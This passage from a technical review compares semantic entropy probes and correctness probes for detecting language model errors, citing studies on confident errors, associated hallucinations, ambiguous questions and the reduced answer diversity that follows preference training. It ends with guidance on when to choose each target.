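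However, a probe can detect more than the reader's output reveals. Rathmayr and colleagues also prompted each reader to judge whether the answer contained anything unsupported. These judgements had AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.73, each at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. They used a single untuned prompt, and a better one might narrow the gap. Still, the result makes it unlikely that probes in general detect only the judgement a model would give if prompted.

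### Self-judgement and answer-token entropy are not semantic entropy

Self-judgement applies to each answer separately, so a model can endorse one of its answers to a question and reject another. Semantic entropy has only one value per question, so Lu's sample could not test it as an error detector. The sample included one right and one wrong answer to every question, which would give semantic entropy an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

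Patel and colleagues used the entropy of the answer letters, which is closer to semantic uncertainty. A multiple-choice question lists the possible answers and gives each its own letter, so the spread over letters is also a spread over meanings. But in free text, token entropy also reflects differences in wording.

One result from Kumaran and colleagues suggests that self-judgement and measures based on repeated sampling may depend on different parts of the hidden state. They sampled 20 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were right. Its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.007 with those of the verdict probe, no more than expected for two random directions. The share of right answers differs from semantic entropy because it requires an answer key, and two probes with a low cosine similarity may still behave alike. Even so, it would be unsafe to assume that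 findings about self-judgement also hold for semantic entropy.

The studies support part of Kossen and colleagues' argument. Probes can predict labels that come from the model on a new task even when they can't predict correctness there, as in all eight of Lu's transfers and one of the two tested by Kumaran and colleagues. A direction for self-judgement that is shared across tasks would also help explain why some correctness probes transfer at all, even though Azizian and colleagues found that probes for different tasks mostly point in different directions.

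They give less support to the idea that changing the label matters much. On Lu's disagreements, the direction trained on correctness labels alone tracked self-judgement almost as well as the direction built from self-judgement labels. The self-judgement direction was ahead by 0.025 on average and by 0.09 at most, and it was slightly behind in two of the eight transfers.

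## When is semantic uncertainty the better target, and when does it miss errors?

Semantic entropy is usually the better target when there are no reference answers to train on, or when the probe will be used on unknown tasks. It works only if the model's wrong answers tend to vary from sample to sample. A semantic entropy probe misses errors that the model repeats every time, and it raises false alarms on questions with several right answers. Correctness probes also do worse on repeated errors, though in most tests they can still detect some of them.

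### Two conditions for a new task

A semantic entropy probe can detect errors on a new task only if hidden states still predict entropy the way the probe learned, and if high entropy still goes with wrong answers.

Both conditions held when Kossen and colleagues added passages to the TriviaQA questions. Entropy and the probe's predictions fell as Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%. But in the self-distillation study by Phillips and colleagues, entropy was a weak sign of error on MMLU. Even a probe that reproduced entropy exactly would have scored slightly lower there than the correctness probe.

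About 200 questions from the new task are enough for a rough check:

1. Sample ten answers to each question and compute the semantic entropy.
2. Measure how well the probe's scores separate high from low entropy. This needs no reference answers.
3. Grade the model's ordinary answer to each question, and measure how well the sampled entropy detects the wrong ones.

If the probe fails at step 2 but entropy does well at step 3, retraining the probe on questions from the new task may fix the problem, and nobody has to grade the training answers. If entropy fails at step 3, a better probe will not help.

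With 100 right and 100 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. With only 20 wrong answers among the 200, the margin is about 0.12, so tasks the model rarely fails need a larger sample. The graded answers also help set the cut-off above which the system flags an answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) warns that entropy thresholds tuned on one mix of questions will not transfer directly to another.

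### The ceiling set by confident errors

Suppose a hypothetical model gives 100 wrong and 100 right answers, and 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones have high entropy. A detector that perfectly separates high from low entropy ranks 70 × 90 = 6,300 of the 10,000 right–wrong pairs correctly and 30 × 10 = 300 incorrectly. The other 3,400 are ties, which count as half, so its AUROC is 0.80. It misses 30% of the errors because the model answered consistently in those cases.

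A real probe reads entropy imperfectly. Let $t$ be the share of wrong answers with high entropy, $f$ the share of right answers with high entropy, and $A_H$ the probe's AUROC for predicting high entropy. If the probe's score says nothing more about correctness once the entropy label is known, its AUROC for detecting errors is

$$A_{\text{error}} = 0.5 + (t-f)(A_H-0.5)$$

With an $A_H$ of 0.85, the 0.80 in the example becomes 0.71. If only 40% of the wrong answers on a new task had high entropy, the ceiling would drop to 0.65, even for a probe that predicted entropy perfectly. Real probes can score somewhat above the formula's value, because their scores also vary within the high- and low-entropy groups.

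The missed errors matter more than you would guess from the AUROC. If the model in the example answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, the perfect detector flags 140 of the 200 wrong answers and 80 of the right ones. Withholding the flagged answers lowers the error rate from 20% to 7.7%, but the 60 remaining errors reach the user, marked as safe.

### Errors that the model repeats in every sample

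Confident errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the model is wrong in nearly half of the cases where all its sampled answers share one meaning.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same as the model's greedy answer. It counts these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors, which lowers the maximum share of errors that semantic entropy can detect.

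They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using SciQ and TriviaQA. Each set of test data had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The wrong answers were all self-consistent errors in one set and all errors that varied in the other. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models and datasets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
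| Semantic entropy from samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Correctness probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Correctness probes on two models, trained on the other dataset | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail on the self-consistent errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them for having no variation in meaning. Correct answers cannot have lower entropy than these errors, which explains why most of semantic entropy's scores are below 0.5.

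The correctness probes' scores are more informative, but they may overstate how well the probes would do in ordinary use. The probes were trained on the same type of error they were tested on, and collecting that training data requires both graded answers and repeated sampling. A probe trained on an ordinary mix of errors might do worse. Transfer was also tested only between two sets of short factual questions.

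A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because different models seldom make the same ones. Llama-3.1-70B repeated only 9.6% of those made by Qwen2.5-14B. One detection method gives the second model the first model's answer to read and trains a probe on the second model's hidden states. It then takes a weighted average of that probe's score and the score from a probe on the first model.

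### Wrong answers from learned associations

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for confident errors. Texts about Barack Obama often mention Chicago, so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. The model is using what it has learned about Obama, much as it would to give a correct answer. The paper calls this an associated hallucination. In an unassociated hallucination, the model has learned little about the person and produces a plausible name or date that hardly depends on who the person is.

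To separate the two, the researchers wrote 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates, and had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. They then blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that the model could no longer use information from those tokens in its answer. They measured how much this changed the output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{M(v)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{M(v)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

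Here $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each token $v$ before and after blocking. The divergence is zero if blocking doesn't change these probabilities. A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for right answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

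The table shows how well different detectors separated each type of error from right answers on LLaMA.

| Detector | AUROC, associated | AUROC, unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
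| Agreement in meaning among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |

The first three detectors are correctness probes. They did badly on associated hallucinations even after training on 1,000 of them and 1,000 right answers, so a lack of suitable examples cannot explain the failure. In the upper layers, the hidden states of associated hallucinations largely overlapped with those of right answers, while unassociated hallucinations formed a separate cluster. The model's output probabilities were concentrated on a few tokens for both right answers and associated hallucinations, but were more spread out for unassociated ones.

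Confident errors are therefore not by themselves a reason to prefer correctness labels. On associated hallucinations, agreement among samples, the closest of these detectors to semantic entropy, scored 0.62. The best correctness probe scored only 0.07 higher, and both scores are too low to rely on.

Training on associated hallucinations can make a correctness probe worse at detecting other errors. When Cheang and colleagues trained probes on both associated and unassociated hallucinations, the AUROC for unassociated ones fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8. This fits the idea that correctness labels are harder to learn when they depend on facts outside the model. However, the mixed training set had the same total number of errors, so it contained fewer unassociated ones, which may explain part of the drop.

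Fine-tuning the model to refuse had the same problem. After LLaMA was trained to refuse prompts that led to unassociated hallucinations, it refused 82% of new prompts of that type, but only 28% of those that led to associated hallucinations. It also refused 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly. When it was trained on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new prompts of that type.

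The balance between the two types depends on how well known the people are. Cheang and colleagues measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views and split the people into three groups. LLaMA's answers in the highest and lowest groups were:

| Popularity | Right | Associated hallucination | Unassociated hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest | 52% | 14% | 34% |

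Associated hallucinations made up about 1% of the errors about the least-known people and 29% of those about the best-known. If each type of error were equally easy to detect in both groups, this difference alone would lower the AUROC for agreement among samples from about 0.84 to 0.78. Users probably ask about famous people more often than obscure ones, so tests on obscure facts may overstate how useful uncertainty is in practice.

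The two types of error are less distinct than their names suggest. The cut-off between them is the average for right answers, so many right answers also fall below it, and some "unassociated" errors must depend partly on the person. The study also covers only short completions about four kinds of personal fact.

### Confident errors when the model knows the answer

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it has just answered correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such errors in three steps:

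1. They asked each question six times in a standard format, and counted the answer as known if all six responses matched the reference.
2. They asked the known questions again with differently worded but ordinary prompts, and kept the ones the model now got wrong.
3. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer and kept those above a threshold.

Rewording the prompt led to errors on about 3% to 14% of known questions, depending on the model, dataset and style of prompt. For example, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean at first, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt told it to be factual.

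Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions were confident, depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty. Measured by semantic entropy, the share for Mistral-7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, and for the instruction-tuned version it was 23% and 31%. The threshold for confidence was the one that best separated right answers from wrong ones in a balanced sample. A looser threshold would have counted more errors as confident.

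Simhi and colleagues then tested which methods caught these confident errors. Methods based on certainty detected errors well in general but did much worse on confident ones, while a linear correctness probe did only slightly worse on them. The best method was a probe trained on a set in which 65% of the errors were confident, and it beat the existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

The test was harder for certainty-based methods because the researchers selected errors for high certainty. They also trained and tested the probes on the same datasets. In a separate test, probes lost less than 5 percentage points when moved to a different prompt style, but that is a much smaller change than a new task.

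These probes may have done better than those of Cheang and colleagues because the model had learned the right answer. Its hidden state might then contain traces of that answer that would otherwise be missing. Neither study tests this explanation directly.

Correctness labels also seem to help with common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs on TruthfulQA of 0.80 to 0.94 for correctness probes and 0.55 to 0.60 for semantic entropy across four models. But the study gave the models ready-made right and wrong answers to each question, and semantic entropy cannot separate two answers to the same question. On three more ordinary datasets with Qwen2-7B, a detector using hidden states scored 0.91 to 0.97, and asking the model whether the answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95.

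The correctness probes' advantage on misconceptions also did not transfer by itself. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA averaged 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five instruction-tuned models, so a correctness probe seems to need labels from varied datasets to detect confident errors on a new task.

### High entropy without error

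A semantic entropy probe can raise a false alarm when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model is asked many times for an animal that lives in the desert, and it gives five right answers equally often, including a camel, a scorpion and a fennec fox. It is never wrong, but its semantic entropy is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, so a probe that predicts this entropy correctly will raise a false alarm. More generally, $N$ equally likely right answers give an entropy of $\ln N$.

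Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one accepted any of several answers, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models and scored them by PRR, discarding at most 75% of the answers. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several right answers.

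Sequence probability has the same problem as semantic entropy. It fell from 0.580 to 0.417, because a model that splits its probability among several good answers gives each one less. A correctness probe could in principle avoid this if every valid answer were labeled correct in its training data, but Goloburda and colleagues did not test methods that use hidden states.

Vague questions mostly led to errors with low uncertainty. The models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it confidently, with lower measured uncertainty than for ordinary wrong answers. Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to a vague question as an error, and semantic entropy scored 0.444 when these questions were mixed with the single-answer ones. If a model's samples instead follow different interpretations, the entropy will be high even though each answer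 may be right under its own interpretation.

*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds that knowing whether a question is ambiguous helps predict errors from uncertainty. The method needs training questions labeled as ambiguous or clear, which partly removes semantic entropy's advantage of not needing labels.

Answers can also differ only in their level of detail, as with the BSkyB launch dates. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) proposes representing the logical relations between such answers as a graph instead of sorting them into separate meanings.

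### Less varied answers after preference training

Most chat models go through preference training, which rewards answers that people or other models prefer. Two common methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) cites several studies that found less varied output after this training.

The mathematics of the training objective suggests why. Suppose a model starts with probabilities $\pi_0(A)$ and $\pi_0(B)$ for two answers, and a share $p$ of raters prefer A. Under the standard model of preferences, the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise the objective satisfy

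$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the model starts at 50% for each answer, 60% of raters prefer A, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ratio becomes $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. The model now gives answer A 98% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent the majority preference in this way.

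In this example, semantic entropy falls from 0.69 to about 0.09, and ten samples all agree about 84% of the time. The model has learned which answer raters prefer, but if they could not tell which answer was true, training added no information about the facts.

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) found that ten samples from a preference-trained model formed a single cluster on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, so it cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The entropy of the token probabilities still had an AUROC of about 0.60 on these questions. On the first 200 questions, the share with a single cluster was 28.5% for the chat version of Qwen3-14B and 1.0% for the base version.

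The share varied greatly between models, at 5.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for Mistral-7B. In one series of models trained from the same base, it rose from 0% to 1.5% after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 4.0% after DPO. With 200 questions, the last increase is from three questions to eight, which is weak evidence for Liu's conclusion that DPO is the cause. A second series, trained with a different recipe, reached only 0.5%.

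The clustering was also crude. Liu's main method grouped answers that shared enough pairs of letters, which can merge similarly worded answers with different meanings. A method based on text embeddings gave a higher share, 79%. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two versions of Qwen3-14B is large enough to matter.

Training a model to say "I don't know" can also lower its semantic entropy. *Epistemic Observability* points out that a model that consistently gives this response has low entropy, just as it does when it gives a confident correct answer. This is harmless if the system handles refusals separately. But some questions that used to have high entropy would now be labeled low, so a semantic entropy probe needs new labels after this training.

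Liu suggests that methods trained on the spread of a model's answers could take their labels from a base model, whose answers are more varied than a chat model's. But the base model's uncertainty might not match the chat model's, and Liu did not test the idea.

### Reasoning models and long answers

There is little direct evidence about semantic entropy probes on reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Both Goloburda et al. and Cheang et al. excluded these models. Many reasoning models are trained through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) studies how this training makes a model's reasoning traces more alike. Liu cites an analysis in which the training raised the entropy of tokens but lowered the entropy of answers.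 If this is typical, the steps may vary while the conclusions agree, so semantic entropy should be computed over the final answers alone.

Entropy may also be harder to predict with a probe at the end of the question, because a reasoning model does most of its computation after that point. But a probe that worked would save more computation than it does with short answers, because it would avoid generating ten chains of reasoning for every question.

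Results for long answers depend on how long the answers are. Kossen and colleagues' probes predicted entropy well for single sentences. The best layers were more often in the middle of the network than with short answers, probably because the last layers mainly serve to predict the next word. But on the longer answers in ProbeDrift, even full semantic entropy was close to chance at detecting errors. Semantic entropy did better when Srey and colleagues tested it on single claims, so a probe for long text should probably score each claim separately.

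### Which target to choose

If there are no reference answers, a semantic entropy probe is the natural choice, because its training labels come from the model itself. Kossen and colleagues suggest training on questions written by another language model, which would allow far more training data. A small graded sample is still needed to check that entropy predicts error. The probe should also predict error better than sequence probability does.

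If future tasks are unknown, the 2024 results support using semantic entropy rather than correctness as the target, at least for short factual answers. The case is weaker for tasks with several right answers or long outputs. If a correctness probe already exists, a method such as Hybrid Back-Off can reduce its errors on unfamiliar inputs by relying on sequence probability instead.

A correctness probe is usually better for one fixed task with many reliable labels. Any shortcuts the probe learns do little harm while the mix of questions stays the same, but someone should grade a fresh sample from time to time in case the mix changes. Correctness labels also make sense when questions have several right answers and the grader can recognise all of them.

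If confident errors matter most, as they might in medicine or law, semantic entropy is a poor choice on its own. A correctness probe trained on extra examples of confident errors can catch some of them, and a probe on a second model's hidden states can catch more. Both probes may miss errors that come from strong but false associations, so Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources. They also recommend testing detectors separately on these associated errors and on unassociated ones, since a detector can do well on average and still fail on the associated ones.

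If there is enough budget to sample several answers to every question, it is better to compute semantic entropy directly than to predict it with a probe. Direct computation usually detects errors better, and it doesn't depend on hidden states predicting entropy on the new task. It also works for models that provide only text. But like the probe, it misses errors when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, and it wastes money if a preference-trained model nearly always repeats itself. Sampling ten answers to each of a few hundred questions will show how often that happens. A cheaper compromise is to run the probe on every question and sample only when its score is close to the cut-off.
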